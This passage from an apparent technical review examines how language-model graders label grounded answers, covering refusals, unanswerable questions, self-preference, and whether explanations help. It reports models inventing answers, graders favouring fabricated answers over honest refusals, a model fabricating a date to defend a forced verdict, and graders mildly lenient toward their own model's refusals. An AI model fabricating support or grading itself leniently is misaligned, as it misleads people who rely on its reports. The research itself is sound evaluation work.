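The totals are small compared with the benchmark's 1,543 questions, but both graders overused "incomplete". POLLUX wrongly chose it 41 times, mostly for correct answers, and none of its errors involved an answer that really was incomplete. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly chose it 40 times, mostly for wrong answers, and missed it four times. "Incomplete" falls between right and wrong, so a grader may choose it when uncertain. In 21 cases, POLLUX's reasoning was mostly plausible but didn't match the label it then gave.

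Merging the labels would hide many of these errors. The benchmark counts an answer as right if it is correct, with or without extra details, and as wrong otherwise. Under this rule, 58 of POLLUX's 77 errors changed whether an answer counted as right, compared with 47 of DeepSeek-R1's 96. POLLUX was usually too strict, and DeepSeek-R1 was usually too lenient.

These graders had a reference answer, so a grader with only a manual page may find "partial" harder still.

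### The rare label and the catch-all

In the television study, only 12 of the 700 answers were disfluent, and no model produced more than three, which is too few to test a grader on that label. If a grader caught nine of the 12, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall would run from about 43% to 95%. Label counts couldn't be corrected for the grader's confusions either, because nobody could estimate from so few examples how often it confuses disfluency with other errors.

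A developer could write some ungrammatical answers for a test, but these might be easier to spot than real ones. It would probably be simpler to take "disfluent" off the list and check the wording separately, if at all. The label makes more sense for small models, or for languages that a model writes badly.

The catch-all label "Other" was the second most common after hallucination. It covered 36 answers, a quarter of all faults, and reached 9 of 100 for the model trained on answers that GPT-4o had cleaned. Such frequent use suggests that the list is missing a category.

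Many of the answers labelled "other" may have been refusals that sounded like denials, and a label for that fault would have been more useful. In the tutorial's example of "other", a customer asks whether the television supports HDR 10, a video format, and the answer begins "No" before explaining that the document doesn't mention it. The rest of the answer is a proper refusal, but the "No" makes it sound as though the television lacks the feature. All 36 "other" labels were on forum questions, where refusals were common. The model trained on synthetic answers had seven, and adding 100 examples of well-phrased refusals to its training data reduced this to two.

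### Where the categories come from

Lewis and colleagues drew up their eight categories by reading answers to a separate set of development questions. This is probably the best method for a few hundred answers, and a developer could improve such a list by reading the notes annotators wrote for "other". A model can do some of the reading if there are tens of thousands of answers.

For *GRACE*, Pham and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B describe what was wrong with each step in its own words and add up to three short tags, such as "fabricated entity". It found errors in more than 30,000 steps. Another model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers, and an algorithm found 138 dense groups covering 86% of the descriptions. Qwen then named the groups, and people merged them into eight categories.

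The merging took more judgement than you might expect from those numbers. In many groups, the descriptions shared a subject as well as a type of error. "Genealogical Relationship Confusion" and "Geographic and Entity Conflation", for example, both became "Confusion", which means attaching a fact to the wrong person or thing. Nearly all the errors of logic were in one group of about 10,700 descriptions. Pham and colleagues wanted to divide these more finely, so they ran the procedure again on the logical errors alone, with a prompt about the structure of the argument. This produced 53 smaller groups, which they merged into four categories, half of the final list.

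Pham and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with Gemma 4 31B writing the descriptions, and got the same eight categories. This is good evidence that the list doesn't depend on one model's vocabulary, although people again did the merging and some of the matches are loose. For example, Gemma's group "Direct Contextual Contradiction" was placed under "Wrong Argument Reading". The frequency of some errors also differed between the two models. When both models' descriptions were sorted into the original categories, reversed reasoning accounted for 25.7% of Qwen's logical errors and 13.3% of Gemma's.

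None of the eight categories covers incomplete or badly worded answers, because the model was only asked to check steps against the text. A developer building a list for customer service this way would need to ask for any fault that might matter to a customer.

Chirkova and colleagues use a simpler procedure that also works on small collections. A model reads the fault descriptions one at a time and either assigns each to an existing category or creates a new one. The order of the descriptions could affect the result, since the first few determine the categories that later ones can join.

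Experts may also want distinctions that a developer would miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had two scientists comment on 68 answers about the scientists' own papers. The scientists and a model developer turned the comments into 49 codes, or short descriptions of errors, but only 20 were common to both sides. The team merged these into seven broad categories and tested them with ten more scientists. They dropped the code "misleading" because it describes an effect that many different errors can have.

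The labels "incorrect" and "incomplete" were deliberately kept separate because an answer can be either, both or neither, and the two faults need different remedies. The remedy for an incorrect answer is to check its numbers, equations and citations against the source. For an incomplete one, it is a prompt that asks for more detail, or better extraction from tables and figures. Martin-Boyle and colleagues applied both codes when an answer had both faults.

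Even so, incomplete answers were sometimes hard to distinguish from inaccurate ones. One question asked how microphones had been tested before use. The answer correctly named all four types of measurement but left out details such as the sound level used for calibration. The team coded it as incomplete, but the experts also pointed out that the description would be inaccurate without those details, because the measurements depend on them.

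## Unanswerable questions and refusals

Five of the six labels in the television prompt describe the answer, but "answer not available" describes the question and the passage, so a grader could choose it without reading the answer.

To judge whether the system responded correctly, the grader has to determine both whether the question was answerable and whether the system answered or refused. This gives four possible cases, and the six-label prompt gives clear instructions for only one of them.

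| | System answers | System refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage has the answer** | "Good", "partial", "disfluent", "hallucination" or "other", depending on the answer | Improper refusal: no label fits well |
| **Passage lacks the answer** | "Answer not available" and "hallucination" both fit | Proper refusal: "answer not available" and "good" both fit |

The best and worst responses to an unanswerable question can therefore get the same label. Improper refusals are harder to label. "Partial" is probably closest, since the answer leaves out everything the customer wanted, but a grader might well choose "answer not available" because the wording matches the refusal. In the pipeline that Lewis and colleagues built, this mistake would do the most harm. The rewriter would be told that the manual has no answer and would leave the refusal in the training data, where it would teach the model to refuse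 a question it could have answered. Labeling a proper refusal "answer not available" only causes an unnecessary call to the rewriter.

The ambiguity can also badly distort a pass rate. Human annotators labelled 13 of GPT-4o's 50 answers to forum questions good and another 28 proper refusals, so its pass rate was 82%. If a grader labelled all 28 refusals "answer not available" and only "good" counted as a pass, the rate would be 26%. Counting "answer not available" as a pass too could inflate the rate, because invented answers could also get that label. GPT-4o hallucinated in seven of its answers, and if all seven were labelled this way, its pass rate would be 96%.

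This probably had little effect on the cleaning itself, because the training questions came with the right sections of the manual. The ordinary test questions also came with the right sections, and only 6 of the 350 answers to them were proper refusals.

### Two labels for "I don't know"

The human annotators labelled the proper refusals in the table above "I don't know, good" and the improper ones "I don't know, bad". Each label records both what the passage contains and what the system did. The annotators labelled an invented answer to an unanswerable question simply "hallucinated".

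In one of the tutorial's examples, a customer asks how many inches the television sticks out from the wall, but the retrieved passage is about fitting an anti-theft lock. The answer says that the document doesn't mention the distance and only discusses the lock, and the tutorial labels this a proper refusal. The answer about HDR 10 in the previous section is almost the same kind of reply, but the tutorial labels it "other" because it begins with "No". A grader using the six-label prompt could reasonably label both "answer not available", which would hide the misleading "No".

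Refusals were common on the forum questions because the manual often didn't contain the answer. One customer asked about the return policy, but the closest section was about requesting a repair. Lewis and colleagues found that only 26% of their 100 development questions from the forums were answerable. If the test questions were similar, a system that refused every question would have been right 74% of the time, and five of the seven models did worse than that. A separate label for improper refusals would reveal such a system, because about a quarter of its answers would receive that label. The seven models together gave only three improper refusals in 700 answers, so none came close to behaving this way.

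To teach a model to refuse, Lewis and colleagues took 100 training questions, replaced each passage with a random one and had Llama-3 answer from it. When the question was about selecting Dynamic mode, Llama-3 apologized that the section had no information about this. With these examples added, proper refusals to forum questions rose from 25 to 30 out of 50, while hallucinated answers fell only from five to four. Most of the change seems to have come from better wording, given the drop in "other" labels mentioned earlier.

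Checking claims separately doesn't deal with refusals either. In one example, a customer asks about turning on the television by voice, and the answer is that the section doesn't mention this and only covers the power button. *FActScore*, which measures the share of supported claims, splits this answer into two claims and gives it 0.5, although the refusal was appropriate. Presumably the checker rejected the claim that the section doesn't mention voice control, since no line in the passage states this. Lewis and colleagues left the forum questions out of their FActScore results for this reason.

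### Checking the passage first

A grader can avoid the ambiguity by first deciding from the question and passage whether the question is answerable, and then deciding from the answer whether the system refused. A refusal is proper if the question is unanswerable and improper otherwise.

The second decision is easy when the developer controls the wording. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) instructed the answering models to write "I don't know" whenever the passages were insufficient, and used a grader to sort their answers into "I don't know", correct and wrong. A fixed phrase is less helpful to a customer than the kind of refusal Lewis and colleagues wanted, which repeats what the customer was looking for. It also doesn't suit a two-part question when the passage answers only one part.

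Researchers can screen out unanswerable questions before collecting any answers. In *ANAH*, Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024) built a collection of questions in English and Chinese about people, places, things and events. GPT-3.5 checked whether each candidate question could be answered from the reference documents alone, and GPT-4 then chose the best three. Screening makes the answers easier to grade, but the collection can't show how a system handles unanswerable questions. That matters to a company because it can't screen what its customers ask.

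Ji and colleagues also labelled each sentence of an answer, with a "no fact" type for sentences that make no factual claim, such as "I hope my reply is helpful." A bare "I don't know" would presumably belong there. Even after screening, GPT-4's agreement with people was 29% for this type, compared with 90% for sentences without hallucinations. About 2% of sentences were of the "no fact" type.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines answerability more carefully. A passage is sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from it. The grader doesn't need to know the right answer, and a passage with a false answer can still be sufficient. The definition is strict about gaps. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille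 makes the passage sufficient.

Some of the television questions are hard to classify by that standard. One customer asks whether the set can play content from an iPhone, and the passage says only that the SmartThings app is available from the App Store. A helpful shop assistant would probably say yes, but a strict grader would not accept that answer because the passage doesn't state it.

Joren and colleagues tested their definition on 115 human-labeled questions chosen to be difficult. Many of the insufficient passages mentioned the person or thing in the question but didn't answer it. Their prompt has the grader list the smaller questions that must be settled, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, and answer them before deciding whether the passage is sufficient.

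| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | No | 93.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% |
| Model trained to test whether the passage implies the reference answer | Yes | 82.6% |
| Search for the reference answer in the passage | Yes | 80.9% |

Gemini did better without the reference answer than the other two methods did with it, but the first two rows differ by only seven questions.

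An accuracy of 93% may be too low for finding improper refusals when they are rare. The television study had 172 proper refusals and three improper ones. A check that was wrong on 7% of each kind would label about 12 of the proper refusals as improper, four times the number of real cases. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a developer should still read the refusals a grader labels improper before acting on the count.

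Joren and colleagues also used the human labels to see how five models behaved when the passage was insufficient.

| Answering system | Refused | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 7.7% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 27B | 55.8% | 9.6% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 9.6% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 9.6% | 40.4% |

When the passage was sufficient, the same models refused between 2% and 11% of the time.

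"Correct" here means that the answer matched a reference answer. A model can match it without a sufficient passage if it already knows the answer or guesses right on a yes-or-no question. Under the television study's definition, all of these correct answers would count as hallucinations because the passage doesn't support them. The choice of definition affects which model looks best. GPT-4o gave the fewest wrong answers, but Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the fewest unsupported ones, 27% against GPT-4o's 38%. These differences are rough because they come from only about 52 questions.

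### Preferring an answer to a refusal

Some graders seem to prefer any answer with content to a refusal. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested this with ContextualJudgeBench, in which the grader chooses the better response from each of 2,000 pairs. Under their rules, the grader first decides whether refusing was right. It compares the responses only if both try to answer, first on support, then completeness, then brevity.

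Each pair in two groups of 250 pairs contains a refusal and a substantive answer. In the first group, the passage contains the answer, and a language model wrote the unnecessary refusal. In the second, the passage lacks the answer, and a language model wrote both the proper refusal and an invented answer. Each grader judged every pair twice, with the two responses in reverse order the second time, and scored a point only if it chose correctly both times. Random choice would score 25%.

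| Grader | Answerable: chose the answer | Unanswerable: chose the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| SFRJudge 70B | 87.6% | 32.4% |
| Skywork 8B | 60.8% | 12.0% |

The last two models had extra training as graders, which seems to have made them worse at recognising proper refusals. Xu and colleagues suggest that this training favours substantive responses. o1 did best on the whole benchmark, scoring 96% when the substantive answer was better and 48% when the refusal was better. The 96% is less impressive given the 48%, because a grader that always preferred the substantive answer would score 100% and 0%.

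MiniCheck, the small claim checker, came close to that pattern, with 93.6% and 20.4%. Xu and colleagues compared the probability of support it gave each response, so on unanswerable questions it usually rated an invented answer above an honest refusal. This looks like the same weakness behind the 0.5 score for the refusal about voice control, since an invented answer at least shares words with the passage.

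When Xu and colleagues gave graders only the rule for the pair being compared, instead of the full sequence of rules, unanswerable questions were among the groups that improved most. The gains across the benchmark were modest, but they support asking about refusals in a separate step. Choosing between two responses is also a different task from labelling one, so a grader with this bias might still label a refusal correctly when given only that response.

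Training on the right examples helps much more. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues) trained graders that score each response, using only 4,000 pairs of responses. In about a tenth of the pairs, the better response was a proper refusal. To get difficult refusals, it used questions that were missing a passage needed for the answer but often still had others on the same subject, and skipped those the source dataset already marked as unanswerable.

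Their four graders chose the refusal in 66% to 83% of ContextualJudgeBench's unanswerable pairs, and the answer in about 92% of the answerable ones. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which also scores each response separately and had a training set 20 times larger, chose the refusal in only 8% of the unanswerable pairs, far below chance. Random choice would score 50% for graders of this type, because the order of the responses can't affect them, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

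Coman and colleagues also trained their graders on the same kind of pairs without the passages. Accuracy on the whole benchmark fell from 70–76% to 52–57%. The graders evidently couldn't learn the task from the style of good and bad responses alone. This makes sense for refusals, because whether a refusal is proper depends on the passage.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that, on ContextualJudgeBench, many open and specialised models still preferred an attempted answer when the passage was insufficient. Further training improved the results in most categories, though the training data included pairs from the benchmark's own collection.

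### Refusals that look like false alarms

A refusal can also contain a factual error, which makes it hard to tell whether a grader was right to flag it. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) encountered this problem in *Eval-Pair Matrix* while testing whether graders favour answers from their own model.

They took 300 questions with source passages and had a language model change one fact that the answer depended on, in every passage that stated it. In one case, the model changed the rise in attendance in the women's basketball league during Caitlin Clark's first season from 48% to 35%. Automatic checks tested, among other things, whether the altered passages agreed with each other and no longer contained the original value. The main results use the 275 questions that passed every check.

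GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages and were told to refuse if the evidence was insufficient or inconsistent. The same three models then graded every answer against the original passages and were not told about the alterations. An answer that faithfully repeated "35%" was therefore wrong according to the original passage. The full experiment produced 897 answers and 2,683 verdicts.

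The table gives each grader's F1 for finding answers that had adopted the false claim.

| Grader | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 85.3 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| Grok | 83.4 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Gemini | 87.8 | 81.4 | 87.9 |

The average is 84.4 when a model grades its own answers and 83.4 when it grades another model's. All three graders did worst on Grok's answers, where their precision was 78% to 80%, while on GPT's it was 89% to 94%. Grok also refused most often, in 25% of its answers, compared with 18% for Gemini and 5% for GPT.

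Refusals lowered precision because the graders often flagged them even though these answers hadn't adopted the false claim. The next table covers only answers that avoided the claim.

| What the answer did | Verdicts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reported conflicting evidence | 51 | 90.2% |
| Refused or called the evidence insufficient | 376 | 34.6% |
| Was off the subject or unusable | 606 | 4.1% |
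| Gave the original fact despite the altered passages | 42 | 0% |

These apparent false alarms can include correct flags, because the graders had to report any factual error, while the scoring only recorded whether an answer contained the planted error. In one case, GPT avoided the planted error but credited a lease-accounting rule to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, when the passages credited a different body. Grok correctly flagged the answer, but the flag counted as a false alarm.

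A person reviewed 25 of the apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them. In 22, the answer contained another real error. In two, it had adopted the planted error after all, and one case was unclear.

Many of the flags probably arose because the system read altered passages while the grader read the originals. A system that reports a conflict in the altered passages is wrong about the originals if those agree. Likewise, a refusal that was right for the passages the system read can be wrong for the ones the grader read. The same mismatch could occur outside the experiment if a developer grades old answers against a newer edition of the manual.

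The review is weaker evidence about refusals than its total of 25 flags suggests, because only eight of those flags were on refusals. Seven were on reports of conflicting evidence. None of the eight was a false alarm, but the true rate for refusals could still be as high as about 31%. One person reviewed all the flags and took a strict view of what the passages supported. Selvam and Ghosh use the review to explain how the flags arose, which it does well. They do not present it as an estimate of how often graders raise false alarms.

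### Do graders favour their own model?

Comparing averages can't answer this, because each model's answers differ in difficulty and in how many are refusals. Selvam and Ghosh instead compared the three graders on the same answer. For each answer, they calculated

$$d = v_{\text{own}} - \frac{v_1+v_2}{2}$$

where $v_{\text{own}}$ is the verdict of the model that wrote the answer, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the verdicts of the other two (1 for a flag, 0 for none). A negative average means that models flag their own answers less often than the other two graders do.

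The graders were about as good at catching the planted error in their own answers as in other models' answers. On answers that had adopted the error, the average difference in recall was −0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). The difference ranged from −3.8 for GPT to +6.0 for Gemini, but Gemini's figure mostly reflects stricter grading, since it caught more errors than the other graders in every model's answers. Averaging over all three models largely cancels differences in strictness.

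Among answers that had avoided the planted error, models flagged their own 4.3 points less often than the other graders did (interval −6.6 to −2.0). Selvam and Ghosh attribute this to the mismatch between the scoring and the graders' task, and don't consider it evidence of leniency. The mismatch explains why the flags counted as false alarms, but it applies equally to all three graders of an answer, so it doesn't explain why one of them flags less. If most of the flags were right, as the review suggests, a model that flags fewer of its own refusals could be missing real errors in them. The reviewer found no missed errors in 31 unflagged answers that had avoided the planted error, but none of the 31 was a report of conflicting evidence. Models may therefore still be mildly lenient towards their own refusals, and a developer can avoid this risk by using a different model as the grader.

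## What the short explanation does

A short explanation lets a person check what an ambiguous label such as "answer not available" means in a given case. Explanations may also help the grader choose the right label, give a rewriter something to act on, and show whether two annotators who chose different labels had noticed the same fault.

An explanation can be good for one of these uses and useless for another. If the grader writes it after the label, it can still help the rewriter fix the answer, but it can't improve the label. A convincing explanation that names the wrong fault may reassure a person checking the label and lead the rewriter to the wrong part of the answer.

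### Label first or explanation first

A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends only on the prompt and the words before it. Let $x$ be the whole prompt, including the question, the passage and the answer, and let $e$ be the explanation. A grader that writes the label $\ell$ first produces the pair with probability

$$p(\ell, e \mid x) = p(\ell \mid x)\; p(e \mid x, \ell)$$

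and one that writes the explanation first produces it with probability

$$p(\ell, e \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\; p(\ell \mid x, e)$$

The label depends on the explanation only in the lower formula. The six-label prompt follows the upper formula, so its explanations can't have affected its labels.

Amazon instead puts the explanation before the rating. In AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, a page of grading prompts for its Bedrock service, some prompts end by telling the grader to explain first and then answer. Others, including the one for faithfulness, put a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field. The grader has to explain every rating, including the good ones.

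Label-first prompts are still in use, and they can work well on easy tasks. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash label short answers as refusals or hallucinations, then give its confidence and a reason. They checked 200 answers by hand and agreed with the grader's label on all of them. But the questions were about invented people and things, so any definite answer was a hallucination, and giving the reason first could hardly have improved the labels.

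The order should matter less for reasoning models, which think before they reply. Even if the label is the first word of the reply, it depends on that hidden reasoning. GPT-4o, the grader in the television study, is not a reasoning model.

A grader sometimes states one verdict and then reasons its way to another. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that graders choosing the better of two responses did this on up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the test condition. A program that reads only the first word would record the initial verdict instead of the final one. With the six-label prompt, a developer could catch such a reversal after "partial" by reading the explanation, but not after "good", because the reply ends there.

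### Whether explaining improves the label

The best-known early experiment is in Chiang and Lee's *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023). They had ChatGPT rate news summaries and chat replies on four qualities each, and changed only the instructions for how to respond. The table gives the correlation with human ratings, and its middle column averages their figures for all eight qualities. Rating groundedness (whether a chat reply is based on supplied facts) is the closest to grading against a passage.

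| Output | Average of eight qualities | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Free reply | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Explanation, then score | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Explaining helped whether it came before or after the score, and Chiang and Lee found neither order clearly better. The third row is puzzling because the explanation came after the score. They suggest that a model told to explain its rating gives one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ones. This is possible because the request for an explanation is part of the prompt $x$, so it can affect the score even though the explanation comes later.

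When ChatGPT was free to reply in any form, it still mostly gave a bare number, yet the average correlation rose about three-quarters as much as it did when an explanation followed the score. Perhaps the instruction to give only a score had lowered the correlation, and removing it accounts for most of the gain. Chiang and Lee also averaged 20 ratings of each text, so their results may not carry over to a grader that gives each answer a single label, once.

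Later comparisons of the two orders found small differences or none. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave three models 500 real-world claims with evidence and asked them to decide whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim.

| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

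Only Llama gives a clear test of the order, because Qwen reasoned before replying in both cases and LLaDA is a diffusion model, which doesn't have to write its reply from left to right. Llama's improvement was about 14 claims in a single run, so it could be due to chance. *CLEV* (2025), which graded free-form answers against a reference answer, found no significant difference between the two orders in accuracy or agreement.

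Devasier also found that explaining can reduce accuracy. When LLaDA had to write 90% of its justification before settling on a verdict, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. It often had the right verdict early, then made a mistake in the justification and changed the verdict to match.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a larger experiment that compared explaining first with not explaining. It used 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. People chose the better response, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and twelve graders then did the same. When a grader judged all five criteria in one call, explaining first raised its average F1 by 1.4 points. When it judged each criterion in a separate call, explaining first lowered its average F1 by 1.5 points and its F1 for truthfulness by 4.6 points.

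The gain in single calls came from the three weakest graders, which improved by 7.0 points on average. A program could also read more of their verdicts. Six of the other nine graders got worse, and the published averages imply a loss of about half a point across the nine.

The drop for truthfulness may have to do with ties. People called 72% of the pairs equally truthful, and the graders chose ties too rarely even without explaining. Perhaps having to write several sentences about truthfulness alone leads a grader to report a difference that people didn't see. Having to explain why an answer is sound might similarly lead it to report a fault that isn't there.

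Reasoning models seem to gain little from thinking longer when grading. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten of them mark 600 answers correct or incorrect, with the known answer supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and lowering reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither accuracy nor leniency, the share of a grader's errors in which it marks a wrong answer correct. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but they combined definitions, examples and a reasoning procedure, so it isn't clear which part helped.

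The accuracy figure somewhat overstates the graders' accuracy. For 553 of the 600 answers, the "true" label was whatever at least 90% of the grader set-ups had chosen, so a mistake that nearly all of them made would count as correct. The study compared less reasoning with more, but did not test graders without any reasoning.

Other studies suggest when reasoning is worth having:

- Small models benefit most. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters scored 84.45 on a multilingual test with reasoning and 75.57 without it.
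- Detailed criteria leave less for reasoning to add, as *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.
- The task matters too. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that reasoning helps with mathematics and code, where the grader has to check steps. On factual recall and short questions it rarely changes the verdict, and it sometimes makes a verdict worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

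Some of the evidence for having graders explain their grades shows that it makes them more consistent, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), graders' scores for single answers matched their choices between pairs less often when they had to skip the explanation, although a few of the best models stayed consistent on hard items. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning made scores vary less from prompt to prompt but hardly improved the graders' ability to tell good texts from bad.

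None of these studies tested the six-label task. Searching a manual page for a step missing from the answer seems closer to checking code than to recalling a fact, and the prompt's one-sentence definitions leave the model much to work out. An explanation before the label might therefore help more here than it did in *CLEV*, at least for a model that doesn't already reason.

### Whether "good" is the easy choice

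In the six-label prompt, the grader could favor "good" because it is the only label it doesn't have to explain. Chiang and Lee guess that models lean towards ratings that are easy to explain. If so, a grader should lean most towards a label that needs no explanation. But this is only a guess, and their prompts required an explanation for every rating.

Graders can also be lenient for other reasons. GPT-4o passed nearly all the faulty answers in the FACTS Grounding tests even when the prompt told it to think step by step before every verdict.

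A developer could test the idea by running three versions of the prompt on the same human-labelled answers. The first would be the original. The second would also require a short explanation after "good", such as the lines of the manual that support the answer. The third would put the explanation before every label. If the second version missed fewer faults than the first, the requirement to explain "good" would be responsible, because the explanation comes too late to affect the label. Any further improvement in the third version would come from the explanation itself. The developer should also count false alarms, because a grader that has to justify every label may just find fault more often.

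### Whether the explanation names the real fault

A grader can choose the right label for the wrong reason. It might correctly label an answer "partial" but cite a missing detail that no customer needs instead of the missing menu path.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Each test item paired a correct answer with a flawed one in which GPT-4o had planted one error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overly broad claim or a missing qualification. Seven graders wrote a few sentences of explanation and then chose the better answer. For each grader, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked 100 explanations from cases where the grader had chosen correctly. An explanation passed only if it identified the planted error, so calling one answer "more accurate" or naming a different error was not enough.

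Of the 700 explanations, 622 (89%) passed. A person reviewed 120 of them, including all 78 that had failed. The reviewer thought ten of the failures should have passed, six of which concerned missing qualifications, and rejected none of the 42 passes. Counting those ten as passes raises the pass rate to about 90%. The reviewer could see the model's verdicts, though, which probably made agreement more likely.

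The rate varied much more on 245 hard items, each of which at least one grader had got wrong. It ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are very rough because they seem to come from only about nine and twelve explanations, respectively. Their 95% confidence intervals are 11% to 78% and 75% to 100%.

A high pass rate can also hide a poor grader, because it covers only correct verdicts. Li and colleagues therefore multiply two rates:

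$$P(\text{right verdict and right fault}) = P(\text{right verdict}) \times P(\text{right fault} \mid \text{right verdict})$$

On the hard items, GPT-4o-mini's explanations passed 75.0% of the time when its verdict was right, but its verdict was rarely right, so it gave both a right verdict and a passing explanation on only 20.3% of these items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 76.9%.

Explanations for wrong verdicts matter most to someone auditing the labels, and they can be as persuasive as explanations for correct ones. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to infer which verdict a grader's explanation supported, without seeing the instruction or the two responses. When the grader was wrong, readers inferred its verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct verdict from 2%. An auditor therefore has to compare each explanation with the reference passage, because reading the explanation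 alone will catch very few errors.

Models can also invent facts to defend a verdict. Because LLaDA fills in its reply in any order, Devasier could insert a wrong verdict in advance and let the model write the justification around it. The justification supported the wrong verdict in 56% of cases and contradicted it in the other 44%. In one case, the claim was that the US Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. Given a verdict that rejected the claim, the model wrote that the real date was September 26, although the evidence contained no dates.

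Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for a similar problem in ordinary graders. Their graders compared two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program. Sometimes the researchers swapped the names of the two summarizers, which affected both the verdicts and the explanations. The graders became much less sensitive to the names when they first had to write notes on each summary, with quotations from the document, and then score the summaries from those notes without editing them. Quotations should also suit a grader with a manual page, since an auditor can look up a quoted line in seconds.

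Explanations may increase a reader's confidence more than their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 stood in for a user and tried to predict another model's answers to related questions. In one condition, seeing that model's explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 44.5% to 58.6%, mostly because GPT-4.1 guessed more often. Its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 73.3% to 76.8%.

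### Explanations as repair instructions

How much a rewriter needs the explanation depends on the label. The rewriter can fix a disfluent answer without it, and can find a hallucination by comparing the answer with the manual. "Partial" is harder because the rewriter has to decide which details on the page the answer should have included. A wrong explanation would probably do the most damage here too, because it could lead the rewriter to add an unimportant detail and leave out the step the customer needs.

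The television study can't show how much the explanations helped, because Lewis and colleagues gave them to the rewriter every time. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models located hallucinated words more accurately, and corrected them better, with reasoning turned on. This suggests that working out what is wrong helps with the repair, but the evidence is indirect because the same model did both jobs, rather than passing a sentence or two to a separate rewriter. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (2025) describes a system closer to the television pipeline, with a detector trained to explain hallucinations for a separate repair step.

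Multiplying the two rates, as Li and colleagues do, gives a rough idea of how many faulty answers reach the rewriter with a usable instruction. If a grader catches 60% of faulty answers, as in the earlier worked example, and 90% of its explanations name the real fault, the rewriter gets a correct instruction for 54% of them. Better explanations could raise that to 60% at most, so a developer with such a grader should first improve its detection of faults.

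A direct test would take little work. The rewriter would repair the same faulty answers three times, once with only the label, once with the label and the grader's explanation, and once with the label and a person's explanation. Annotators who didn't know which version they were reading would then count the remaining errors. If a person's explanations worked better than the label alone but the grader's didn't, the problem would be the grader's explanations rather than the use of explanations in general.

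### When annotators use a scale differently

Two annotators can notice the same omission and still disagree about how much it matters. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) used written explanations to deal with this in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*. They collected 12,600 human judgments, each with an explanation, of answers to questions about news articles. Five crowdworkers rated each answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all relevant information from the article.

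Agreement among the workers was low, with a kappa of only 0.328 even when the labels were merged into "complete" and "not complete". In one example, the workers disagreed about whether the missing information was minor or major, but several of their explanations mentioned the same omission, that sherpas might not come back. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes a similar pattern in judgments of whether one text follows from another, where different annotators' explanations often discuss the same evidence.

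Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each rating into a score from 0 to 100. It read the article, the worker's rating and explanation, and any sentences the worker had listed as missing. A rubric deducted 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part of the answer. The researchers wrote the rubric after the workers had finished, so a developer could change the scale without collecting new labels.

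Three experts scored 145 of the judgments with the same rubric. The table gives the average distance from the experts' mean score, so lower is better.

| Method | Missing minor | Missing major | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
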